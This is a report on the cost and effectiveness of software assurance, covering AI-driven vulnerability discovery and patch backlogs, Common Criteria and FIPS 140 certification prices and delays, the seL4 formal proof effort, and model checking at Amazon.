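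Fixes have fallen far behind discoveries. A month into Anthropic's programme, people had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws in open-source software but patched only 97, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Some delay is normal because maintainers need time to prepare and release a fix. But curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026.

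Users then have to install the patches. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. In one month, 1,000 people do more work than COCOMO II predicts for writing a program the size of curl. The paper also reports outages at several large organizations in November, which suggest that rushed patches are causing failures.

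### What cheap discovery changes

Defenders can now afford to search an entire program, repeat the search with each new model, and check every change before release. Google does this for Chrome, and in May 2026 its tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. As with fuzzing, attackers who use similar AI models should find many of the same defects, so defenders who search first can fix those defects before attackers find them.

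Attackers can buy the same searches, so leaving code unchecked is more dangerous than it used to be. They can also study a published fix and attack people who have not installed it. Google is therefore trying out two Chrome security releases a week.

None of these searches has shown that a program is free of vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said defects are finite and defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla's engineers wrote soon afterwards that they had not yet found them all. After Google had fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome, version 152 included another 327 security fixes. OpenAI's June search of the Linux kernel automatically produced 24 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control, and a newer model produced 948 five months later.

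A scan of curl with Mythos in May 2026 found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reports that Stenberg concluded the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanning service to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The next release of curl fixed that flaw and 21 others.

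AI searches are also better at finding some kinds of flaw than others. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because an existing tool reliably confirms them when the program runs. No such tool can check whether a program lets the wrong person read a file, because that depends on whom the owner meant to allow.

Defenders can sometimes remove a whole group of flaws at once by changing a program's design. Several people had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering objects that its privileged code relied on, so Mozilla locked those objects by default. AI models later tried this kind of attack many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs.

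## What do security certificates cost, and how long do they take?

A security certificate typically costs a vendor between $100,000 and $750,000 and takes from four months to two and a half years. Certification evaluators check a product against written claims and a published standard, whereas auditors look for flaws wherever they expect to find them. Vendors pay for certificates mostly because governments won't buy some kinds of product without one. Evaluations find flaws, but they probably cost more per flaw than audits, and certified products take longer to fix.

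### How the Common Criteria work

Under the Common Criteria, the vendor first writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions, the conditions in which it will run and the level of scrutiny the vendor wants. For a firewall, the vendor might claim that it blocks all traffic the administrator hasn't allowed, and assume that the machine is in a locked room. The evaluators would then check the blocking but ignore attackers with physical access to the machine.

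The vendor chooses a government-accredited laboratory and negotiates a price with it. The laboratory studies the vendor's documents, tests the product and writes a report. A government body reviews that work and issues the certificate. In the US this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which Congress's auditors examined in GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006). GAO and Heiser (2023), in *Formal Verification and seL4*, describe what each evaluation assurance level (EAL) adds:

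| Level | What the evaluation adds |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification, and a check of the user guidance |
| EAL2 | An informal description of the design |
| EAL3 | Repeats of some of the vendor's tests, and evidence that the vendor looked for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL4 | The evaluators' own search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| EAL5 | A specification and design in semi-formal notation, and resistance to moderately capable attackers |
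| EAL6 | Security requirements in mathematical form, and resistance to highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | A specification and design in mathematical form, and repeats of all the vendor's tests |

Even EAL7 does not require a formal link between the design and the code, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Evaluators connect the two by testing and inspection.

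The level describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product, but not which security requirements they checked it against. In 2006 the operating system Solaris 10 reached EAL4+ (the plus means that it met some extra requirements) under a set of requirements that, according to GAO, covers only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. Heiser, one of the developers of seL4, says that operating systems with EAL4 certificates "get regularly hacked".

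A set of requirements like this, written for a whole type of product, is called a protection profile. NIAP now accepts only products evaluated against profiles it has approved, and Canada and Australia also rely heavily on profiles. Since 2014, countries that recognize each other's certificates do not have to accept one above EAL2 unless it uses a shared profile. Fixed profiles stop vendors from choosing easy claims and let a buyer compare two firewalls.

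Certificates at the highest levels are now rare in the US. According to Heiser, the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded in 2010 that ordinary computer hardware was too complex for the strictest operating-system profile. It later stopped certifying products at EAL5 and above.

### Prices by level

The most detailed official prices are more than twenty years old. NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, collected them from laboratories (Yasin 2004, *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*). Testing at EAL2 cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while EAL4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. US consumer prices have since risen by roughly 70%, so the same work might now cost $170,000 to $290,000 at EAL2 and $500,000 to $1.3 million at EAL4.

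GAO's charts of sampled evaluations at EAL2 to EAL4 go up to $350,000 and 25 months, so none of those evaluations came near the top of Schaffer's price range. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies that put a typical evaluation at $250,000 and two years.

The times are hard to compare because laboratories count from signing the contract to the end of testing, while vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. Vendors also took about six months on average to prepare their documents. The size of the queue gives a rough check. In February 2006, NIAP had 142 products in evaluation, with five to seven more arriving each month. The total had been growing slowly, so at six a month a product must have stayed for about 142 / 6 = 24 months. That is much longer than Schaffer's figure for EAL2, although some of the products were being evaluated for higher levels.

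Official prices are harder to find for EUCC, the European Union's newer scheme based on the Common Criteria. EUCC laboratories also charge commercial rates. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the law behind EU certification. Under the proposal, certification would stay voluntary unless EU or national law required it, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026).

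### The $1,000-a-line rule

For the highest levels, people often quote a rule of thumb that EAL6 certification costs $1,000 per line of code. seL4's developers used it to argue that their proof, at a few hundred dollars a line, was cheap. Their 2009 paper gave the figure as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues called an "embarrassing typo" when they corrected it in 2014. At $1,000 a line, certifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C would cost about $8.7 million, the figure in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, rather than the $87 million implied by the typo.

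The correct figure has little evidence behind it either. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* traces it to Hart's *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* (2004). Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sells the INTEGRITY operating system. He wrote that Green Hills had validated INTEGRITY to the highest aviation standard and was also having it certified to EAL6 or EAL7. He said the costs of "such validations approach $1000 per line of code", but gave no breakdown.

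That sentence combines two standards, and one of the two validations was far from complete. *Integrity at EAL6+* (Ganssle, 2008) reports that INTEGRITY received its EAL6+ certificate only in 2008, after three years in certification and two years of penetration testing by the NSA. A high figure also helped Hart argue that customers should not use Linux in military radios, since certifying a Linux kernel of 300,000 lines at $1,000 a line would cost $300 million.

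People also disagree about what the money covers. Klein describes it as the cost of evaluation, whereas Heiser's slides include design and implementation. If the figure includes the cost of writing the software, it can't be used to calculate the ratio of checking costs to writing costs. Klein concedes that his comparison with seL4 is "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security rather than whether all the software works correctly, and because certification involves more than verification.

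A cost of hundreds or thousands of dollars a line is plausible for software of this kind, given what NASA spent on the Space Shuttle's software. But the rule is one vendor's estimate for one product, so it supports only the conclusion that such software is very expensive.

### Certifying cryptography under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign it and manage keys. US agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive data. NIST runs the validation programme with Canada's cybersecurity agency. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an accredited laboratory tests each module, and the programme then reviews the laboratory's report.

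During the laboratory work, automated tests check that each algorithm gives the right answers, and a separate certificate covers the source of random numbers. In early 2026, the module for the Go programming language had passed all its algorithm and functional tests, but Geomys, the company that maintains it, could not submit it for review until NIST issued the randomness certificate.

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a validation under FIPS 140-3, the current version, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. The cost includes the laboratory's charges, consultants, and NIST's fee, which the laboratory must pay before the review begins.

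Until recently, modules spent much of that time waiting for NIST. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, in the certification database sec-certs, shows that one Amazon module was on NIST's list for at least 377 days before it reached the final stage in June 2026. It waited 329 days for a review to start, and the review and the comments that followed took another 48 days. An Intel module in the same database waited for 250 of its 341 days.

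The queue has since become much shorter. In September 2025, NIST had 236 modules in process and about 15 people working on the programme, according to slides by Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181. Only 13 were waiting for a review, and nine of those had joined in about the past month. The other four came from one manufacturer's group of companies. Another 69 had been under review since 30 July or later, and 51 were back with laboratories that had to answer reviewers' comments.

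The wait for a review of a new module should therefore be weeks instead of most of a year, but the rest of the process still takes months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later it was still in the comment stage.

NIST is also trying to automate the work. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) report on a project to build tools that would let organizations test their own modules and send the results directly to NIST. The project is still demonstrating these tools, so it probably doesn't explain the shorter queue. The queue more likely shrank because NIST planned quicker, more focused reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. If so, NIST may have saved some of the time by checking less.

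### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026, as scheduled, NIST moved the remaining certificates for FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, to a "Historical" list (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The modules still work, but federal agencies should not include them in new purchases (Allison, *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*). Every module on NIST's November list is being validated under FIPS 140-3.

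Buyers now have fewer modules to choose from, especially if they need protection against future quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counts 854 FIPS 140-3 records, of which only 23 cover the new post-quantum algorithms. (NIST's website still gives the number of active modules as over 1,000, so either that figure is out of date or Hurst's collection is incomplete.)

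OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released these algorithms in April 2025 but did not receive its certificate until November 2026, 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products then have to package and test the validated version. Hurst warns that customers who must both migrate and use validated modules can face a deadline they cannot meet.

### What happens when a certified product needs a patch

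A FIPS certificate covers an exact version of a module in a particular configuration, as 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains. If the vendor fixes a vulnerability in the module, the fixed version has no certificate until a laboratory and NIST have processed the change. Until then, a customer who must use validated cryptography has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a fixed one without a certificate. Fixes outside the module don't affect its certificate, which is a good reason to keep the module small.

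NIST has a shorter procedure for fixing published vulnerabilities. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can likewise ask for an evaluation of the changes alone. The cost and time then depend partly on which changes are large enough to need a new evaluation. Eurosmart, which represents the smart-card industry, objected that EUCC's draft rules treated a change as major only if it weakened security. It wanted to include any change that significantly affects the assurance a certificate gives, even an improvement. That would be more consistent, but it could require laboratories to evaluate more security improvements.

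These procedures date from a time when security fixes were less frequent, and none of them is fast enough for the twice-weekly security releases that Google is trying out for Chrome.

### What the money buys

According to NIAP officials, evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. At Schaffer's prices for EAL2, this works out to roughly $33,000 to $85,000 per fix, in 2004 dollars, compared with about $12,000 per finding in OSTIF's audits. The comparison is approximate because NIAP's average includes other evaluation levels and a finding isn't the same as a fix. GAO notes that a vendor could remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

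Evaluation has other benefits. Officials at six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said it had improved how they developed software. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, and most of those said the certificates had helped them decide what to buy. 808bits lists serious flaws in validated products, including a certified security key that was weaker than the ordinary consumer model because of the self-tests that FIPS required. It still considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum because the validation programme drove out a lot of worthless cryptography.

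Critics mainly object to how the money is spent. Heiser says the Common Criteria focus too much on the development process and too little on the finished product. One laboratory told GAO that all 90 products it had evaluated had flaws in their documentation. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty (*Under attack*, 2007) that the scheme was sound and had some benefit but was "not cost-effective".

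A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income also has a reason to be lenient. Heiser cites Anderson and Fuloria's warning of a "race to the bottom", and notes that governments rarely revoke a laboratory's licence. By late 2004, every product that had completed a US evaluation had passed. Vendors may have fixed or removed whatever failed, but a buyer still cannot tell a strict laboratory from a lax one by these results.

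Delay was the agencies' most common complaint. Ten of the 18 told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions. A Cisco director said in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved.

There are answers to these criticisms. Government reviewers check each laboratory's work during the evaluation, and an accreditation body inspects the laboratories every year. Vendors can start an evaluation before they release a product, and those that keep their documents up to date finish sooner. Schaffer said that the critics lacked first-hand knowledge and that the commercial market determined most of the time and cost. She also said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and added or extended security features in about 40%. In reply to GAO's report, the evaluation laboratory atsec (2006) said that vendors and laboratories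 could overcome all the problems the report described.

These replies would be more convincing if NIAP had measured its results. GAO recommended that NIAP consider collecting figures on the flaws found and fixed during evaluations, and the Defense Department agreed. NIAP instead used its limited budget for reorganizing its reviews and charging vendors fees, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

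## How much does a full mathematical proof cost compared with the code?

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about nine times as much effort as designing and writing it, or five times if the work on reusable tools is left out. Its developers estimated that a second, similar proof would take less than three times the effort of writing the code. By comparison, checking ordinary software takes 0.3 to 1.5 times the effort of writing it, and checking the Space Shuttle's software took about 1.9 times. The ratio for a proof may be higher for larger programs, because seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines and the effort of a proof seems to grow faster than the size of the program. The proof figures are all for proofs written by people, before AI systems could do much of the work.

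### Three descriptions of one kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. The microkernel seL4 manages memory, messages, permissions and threads (separately running strands of a program), and leaves almost everything else to ordinary programs. Klein and colleagues in Sydney wrote it and proved it correct in Isabelle between 2005 and 2009.

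The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. In the abstract specification, the scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, may pick any ready thread or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches the queues from the highest priority down and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with pointers, arrays and packed bits.

A tool produced the executable specification by translating a prototype from Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, into Isabelle. Developers could run the prototype on simulated hardware and test programs on it before the C code existed. They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because Haskell programs need supporting software much bigger than the kernel.

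| Level | Lines of code | Lines in Isabelle | Lines of proof linking it to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | none |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | 110,000 |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 55,000 |

The proofs establish refinement, which means that every step the more detailed version can take matches a step the less detailed version allows. If the C scheduler picks thread 7 because it has the highest priority, thread 7 must be one the abstract scheduler could have picked. Together, the two proofs show that the C code never does anything the abstract specification rules out.

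The full seL4 proof, including its libraries, came to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of the kernel's C code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that would fill 3,500 printed pages. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the kernel.

### Why invariants took most of the work

Before the seL4 kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the block's old contents. It does this with one quick comparison in a tree of permissions instead of searching the whole system. That comparison is enough only because the kernel always keeps its records in a certain pattern. A property like this, which holds before and after every kernel operation, is called an invariant.

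The team proved more than 150 invariants. Some are simple, such as that no two objects overlap in memory, or that each link in a two-way list has a matching link back. The hardest ones are about seL4's own algorithms. For example, if a permission to reply to a thread exists anywhere in memory, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

Invariants took about 80% of the effort of the first refinement step, or 6.4 person-years, almost three times the effort of writing the kernel. They required so much work because each one concerns the whole kernel. For the scheduler's list of threads, for example, the team had to show that the scheduler keeps the list in order and that no other operation could accidentally overwrite part of it. A hypothetical kernel with 20 operations and 150 invariants has 3,000 combinations to prove, and one more operation adds another 150. Isabelle can prove many of the easy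 combinations automatically, but people have to prove the rest.

The second step needed only a few new invariants, because the C code followed the executable specification so closely. It took less than three person-years, compared with eight for the first. A team at UCLA that tried to verify a version of Unix in the 1970s also concluded that invariants dominated the work. After five person-years, the team had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs.

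### The effort and the ratios

In 2014 Klein and colleagues published a full account of the effort, including proofs they had added since 2009:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: design, Haskell prototype, documentation and testing | 2.0 |
| Kernel: C code | 0.2 |
| Correctness proof: reusable tools and libraries | 9.0 |
| Correctness proof: specifications | 0.5 |
| Correctness proof: first refinement step | 8.0 |
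| Correctness proof: second refinement step | 3.0 |
| Later: proof of a faster path for messages | 0.4 |
| Later: security proofs | 4.1 |
| Later: proof that the compiled program matches the C code | 2.0 |
| Later: specification and proof for setting up systems on seL4 | 2.0 |

The security figures come from weekly records, but those for the kernel and the original correctness proof are rough estimates. They support several ratios, each of which answers a different question:

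| Question | Person-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the correctness proof take, compared with writing the kernel? | 20.5 / 2.2 | 9.3 |
| How much did the part specific to seL4 take? | 11 / 2.2 | 5.0 |
| How much did all the proofs take by 2014? | 29 / 2.2 | 13.2 |
| How much would a proof of another kernel take? (estimate) | 6 / 2.2 | 2.7 |
| How much more would a proved kernel take in total than a conventional one? (estimate) | 8 / 4 | 2.0 |

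The last ratio is the most encouraging but the least certain, because both of its numbers are estimates. The 8 person-years are a forecast for a new project that uses the same methods. The 4 come from SLOCCount, a program that estimates effort from the number of lines of code. Its estimate is almost twice the 2.2 person-years that seL4's developers needed to write the kernel. The new project would take 3.6 times as much effort as they spent on the code, but only a third more than the 6 person-years another team spent on Pistachio, an earlier microkernel.

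*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, cites the 2014 analysis as showing that verification takes about five times as much effort as good conventional engineering. That is roughly the effort the team spent on the first proof, including tools, divided by the same 4 person-years. The factor of five is therefore an estimate for the first project, whereas the factor of two is a forecast for later ones.

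All these ratios are for a kernel designed to be proved correct. The programmers avoided some common features of C, such as calling a function through a pointer, and the kernel responds to interrupts from devices only at a few chosen points. These choices made the proof easier, but the longest delay before seL4 responds to an interrupt is about ten times what the team thought achievable.

Existing code would probably be harder to prove correct. A German project called Verisoft XT set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine. According to Klein and colleagues, the project eventually abandoned that proof and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealized program instead.

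Once a correctness proof exists, further proofs can take much less effort. The abstract specification is a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and many properties proved about the specification automatically hold for the code. Using the specification, it took 7.4 person-months to prove that programs can't change data without permission. The team estimates that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

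Proving confidentiality, which means that programs can't learn data without permission, took 40.7 person-months. The abstract specification left some choices open, such as which thread runs next, and a kernel could leak a secret through how it makes them. The team therefore had to remove those choices from the specification and update the original proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months.

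### Dollars per line

Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 a line, and the cost of repeating the project at $127 a line. The $362 covers the 22.7 person-years spent on both the kernel and its correctness proof, at about $139,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 20.5 person-years spent on the proof alone cost about $327 a line, hundreds of times the estimated per-line price of auditing curl.

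People who quote the price often misstate what it includes. Heiser's blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) gives a cost of under $400 a line "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries", although the 2014 figure does count them. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, combines $350 a line with 12 person-years, which would imply about $248,000 per person-year. More likely, the price includes the tools but the 12 person-years don't.

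In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) put the cost of proved critical code at $200 to $400 a line. Some of them worked for General Dynamics, which was selling a similar kernel. They estimate that a repeat would cost about $200 a line, well above the $127 that Klein and colleagues published in the same year.

Proof may look cheap beside certification at a supposed $1,000 a line, but it is still more expensive than ordinary development.

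### The defects it found

Students using the kernel and developers adapting it to another type of processor found 16 defects before the main work on the proof of the C code began. Work on the proof then uncovered another 144, or 90% of the total. A small program written by skilled developers can therefore still contain many defects when it already works well enough to use. Thorough testing of the C code might have found more than the first 10%, but nobody had tried it.

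Most of the 144 were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, misread specifications or changes made in one place but not another. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting. Most of the code checked for 255, but one line checked for zero. Many of the mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

The first refinement step had already exposed the deeper flaws. It led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of which fixed errors in the design or algorithms. Typical errors were missing checks on data from users and assumptions that didn't always hold.

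At 150 working hours a month, the second step took up to 37 person-hours for each defect it found, compared with about two for inspections at Lucent. Proof is therefore a labor-intensive way to find defects, but it gives assurance that no similar defects remain in the proved code, which no number of inspections can give.

Proof can also uncover defects in code that developers have tuned for speed. seL4's fast path for messages took 224 processor cycles before the team proved it. The proof revealed a few rare cases that the code handled wrongly, and the checks added to handle them raised the time to 259 cycles. Later tuning brought it down to 227 cycles, compared with 188 for the fastest version without a proof.

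### The cost of changing proved code

When developers change the code, they also have to repair the proof. Isabelle rechecks all the proofs after each change and shows which parts no longer hold.

| Change to seL4 | Writing | Repairing or extending the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | under 1 person-week |
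| Fast path for messages | unknown | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | unknown | 9 person-months |
| Single-use permissions to reply | unknown | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The number of lines changed is a poor guide to proof effort. Adding single-use reply permissions to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took 17% as much effort as the original. The kernel creates one of these permissions when a message arrives and deletes it after the reply. Previously, it created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions. The team had to prove that those conditions also held in many new places. In some places they didn't, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

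The new scheduling method also took a lot of effort to verify because of a single invariant. Previously, the scheduler's queue could contain threads that weren't ready to run, and the scheduler removed them when it found them. In the new version, every thread in the queue must be ready, and the team had to prove this for every operation that affects threads.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis foresaw this problem in 1979. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts, they argued that even a fanatical researcher would not spend years verifying a program that was going to change. seL4 has shown that people can keep a proof up to date for much longer than this argument suggests, but they have to be selective about changes. Its developers try out changes in a separate version and add them to the main one only after discussing them with the people who maintain the proofs.

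Large changes can still take years. In 2026 the company Proofcraft finished proving that seL4's real-time version is correct on one type of processor, work that the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes as "years in the making". Proofcraft now has to adapt the proof to another type. Some of this effort replaces the bug fixing that other projects do, since the proved code shouldn't need it. Code and configurations that the proofs don't cover still need fixes, and version 17 of seL4, also released in 2026, fixed security problems there.

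### Other proved systems

Few other projects have published their effort in as much detail. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, collected figures for more than 30 systems, including these:

| System | Size in thousands of lines | Ratio of specification to code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | 135 | 1 | 6 |
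| mCertiKOS, a kernel | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| mC2, a later kernel from the same project | 6.5 | 17 | 2 |
| HACL*, a cryptographic library | 31 | 3.3 | under 1 |
| Ironclad Apps, a set of secure network applications | 85 | 0.5 | 3 |
| seL4 | over 10 | 100 | 31.2 |

The columns don't measure the same thing in every row. seL4's size counts only the kernel's code, while CompCert's seems to include its proofs, which are in the same language as the compiler. seL4's ratio of 100 must include proofs, because its specifications are only about twice as long as its C code. It must also include many later proofs, since there were only 23 lines of proof per line of C in 2009. The survey doesn't separate the effort of writing the code from the effort of proving it correct, so its figures can't be used to compare the two.

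The two CertiKOS kernels took about 0.3 person-years per thousand lines. seL4's proof took 1.3, even excluding the reusable tools. Some of the difference may be real, since the CertiKOS developers could learn from seL4. But seL4's 31.2 person-years include the kernel, the tools and five years of extra proofs, and the other figures may leave out similar work. The survey also lists Hyper-V as proved functionally correct in 1.5 person-years, although Klein and colleagues say its proof was never finished.

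HACL* and Ironclad Apps relied on automatic provers. People annotate the code with statements such as what must be true when a function starts and ends, and the prover tries to construct the proof. This saves a lot of proof writing, but the annotations still take substantial work. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) cites a small hypervisor with about 2,500 words and symbols of C code and 7,700 of annotations. Cryptographic code is also relatively easy to verify, because each function does a precisely defined mathematical job and depends little on the others.

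### Does a program twice as large need four times the proof?

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to predict the size of a proof. They examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) from four parts of the seL4 proofs and two other large software proofs. For each lemma, they counted the definitions needed to state it and the lines needed to prove it, including the proofs of the lemmas it depended on. In each project, proof length grew roughly with the square of the statement's size.

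This is probably for the same reason that invariants take a lot of effort. Matichuk (2018) explains in *Automation for Proof Engineering* that proving *n* properties over *k* lines of code takes about *n* × *k* lines of proof. A larger program usually has more properties as well as more code, and if both double, the proof becomes four times as long.

Two other studies connect this result to effort. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof in nine projects related to seL4. A separate analysis found that the length of seL4's code grew in proportion to the length of its specification. Together, these results suggest that proof effort grows with the square of program size, while the effort of writing the code grows only a little faster than its size.

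If proof effort grew with the square of program size, a program of 87,000 lines, ten times the size of seL4, would take 1,100 person-years to prove correct, compared with 11 for seL4. If writing the code took ten times as long, the proof would take 50 times as much effort as the writing, up from 5 times for seL4.

There are several reasons to be careful with this calculation:

- The study compared lemmas within each project, not whole programs of different sizes. The 15,018 results also overlap, because one lemma's proof often includes many of the others.
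- The simple count of definitions explained between 15% and 85% of the variation in proof length, depending on the project. The fit improved to between 73% and 94% only after the researchers ignored definitions that a lemma mentioned but its proof never used. Nobody can know exactly which those are until the proof exists, although an experienced person could guess many of them.
- The rate of growth varied widely between projects, so figures from one project can't simply be applied to another.
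- According to Klein and colleagues, a later study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50. Proofs about software were well represented among those 50, so the pattern may be common for programs but not for mathematics in general.

No formula can predict the proof effort for every program. Matichuk points out that a very short program could be correct only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true. That theorem takes one line to state, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it.

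For ordinary programs, a formal specification is still a better basis for an estimate than a description in English. seL4's formal specifications were good predictors of how much code each function needed. A standard method of measuring a program's size from its requirements, applied to the seL4 user manual, was almost no help in predicting this. The abstract specification took only four person-months to write, so a team could write one first and then decide whether it has the resources for the proof.

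The squared relationship is also a reason to build programs from small, separate parts. Ten programs the size of seL4 would need about 110 person-years of proof, compared with 1,100 for one program ten times its size, if people could prove each of the ten without looking inside the others. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* describes an operating system designed this way, with simple modules that seL4 isolates from one another. Kernels are hard to divide like this because their parts depend heavily on one another.

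The BilbyFS file system gives some support for this approach. Its developers wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C code is a correct translation. Proving two of its functions correct took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against reading too much into this result because the two functions totalled only 500 lines. File systems written in Cogent used about twice as much processor time as those written in ordinary C.

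Heiser was nevertheless confident in 2016 that proved software would cost no more than ordinary software "in a few years". Nine years later, *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* still described a proof like seL4's as too expensive for most systems, especially a complete operating system.

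## When do lighter formal methods pay for themselves?

Lighter formal methods can pay for themselves where defects are costly and ordinary tests are unlikely to find them. Checking a design takes an engineer a few weeks, including the time to learn how. Amazon spent 21 person-months setting up checks for part of its S3 storage service, about 9% of the effort that the COCOMO II model predicts for an average program of that size. The seL4 proof, by contrast, took nine times as much effort as developing the kernel. The savings are less certain than the effort required, because most of the figures come from the people who introduced the methods.

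### Three techniques

Model checking starts with a short formal description of a design. A program then explores every state the design can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. Suppose two servers are selling the last seat on a flight, and the rule is that they never issue two tickets for it. Each server takes two steps. It first reads whether the seat is free and then, if so, marks it as taken and issues a ticket. The four steps can happen in six orders, and four of the six break the rule because both servers read "free" before either writes "taken". If a server's two steps are a millisecond apart, ordinary tests will rarely hit the problem. A model checker tries every order and prints one that fails.

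If three servers each take ten steps, those steps could happen in 5.6 trillion different orders. But many orders lead to the same state, which the checker explores only once. Each server can have completed from zero to ten steps, so there are only 11³ = 1,331 combinations of their progress. Data multiplies the number of states, so people usually check small cases, such as three servers with short logs. A check that finds no errors covers only those cases. Amazon and MongoDB, a database company, write many of their designs in TLA+, a mathematical language created by Leslie Lamport.

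A reference model is a much simpler program that should give the same answers as the real one. S3's storage software has an index, a complicated structure built for speed, that records where each piece of data is on disk. Its reference model is an ordinary table in memory. A test applies the same random operations to both. If the test stores "cat" under key 5, runs the routine that frees disk space, and then looks up key 5, both should return "cat". Freeing disk space does nothing in the model, so if the real index returns nothing, that routine has lost data.

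An automatic solver can prove that a chosen property holds for every input. For example, Amazon's cloud customers write policies that allow or forbid requests, and Amazon must deny any request that a policy forbids. The solver searches for a request and a set of policies that break this rule. If it proves that none exist, the rule always holds. If a programmer changed the code to stop at the first policy that allows a request, the solver could find a counterexample in which one policy allows the request and another forbids it.

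### Amazon's design checks

Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, reported that engineers at all levels had learned it and got useful results in two to three weeks. They had used it on ten systems and gave details for six designs:

| Design | Lines of specification | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | 2 |
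| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | 1 |
| DynamoDB database, replication | 939 | 3 |
| EBS disk service, volume management | 102 | 3 |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | 0 |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | 1 |

If each specification took three weeks, the engineers found ten defects in 18 person-weeks, or one for roughly every 60 hours of work. Code inspections at Lucent took about two hours per defect, but the defects at Amazon were much harder to find. Rath had already tested DynamoDB's replication with simulated network failures and written informal proofs of the design. The model checker then found a defect that could lose data after a particular sequence of at least 35 steps. The defect had gone unnoticed in design reviews, code reviews and testing.

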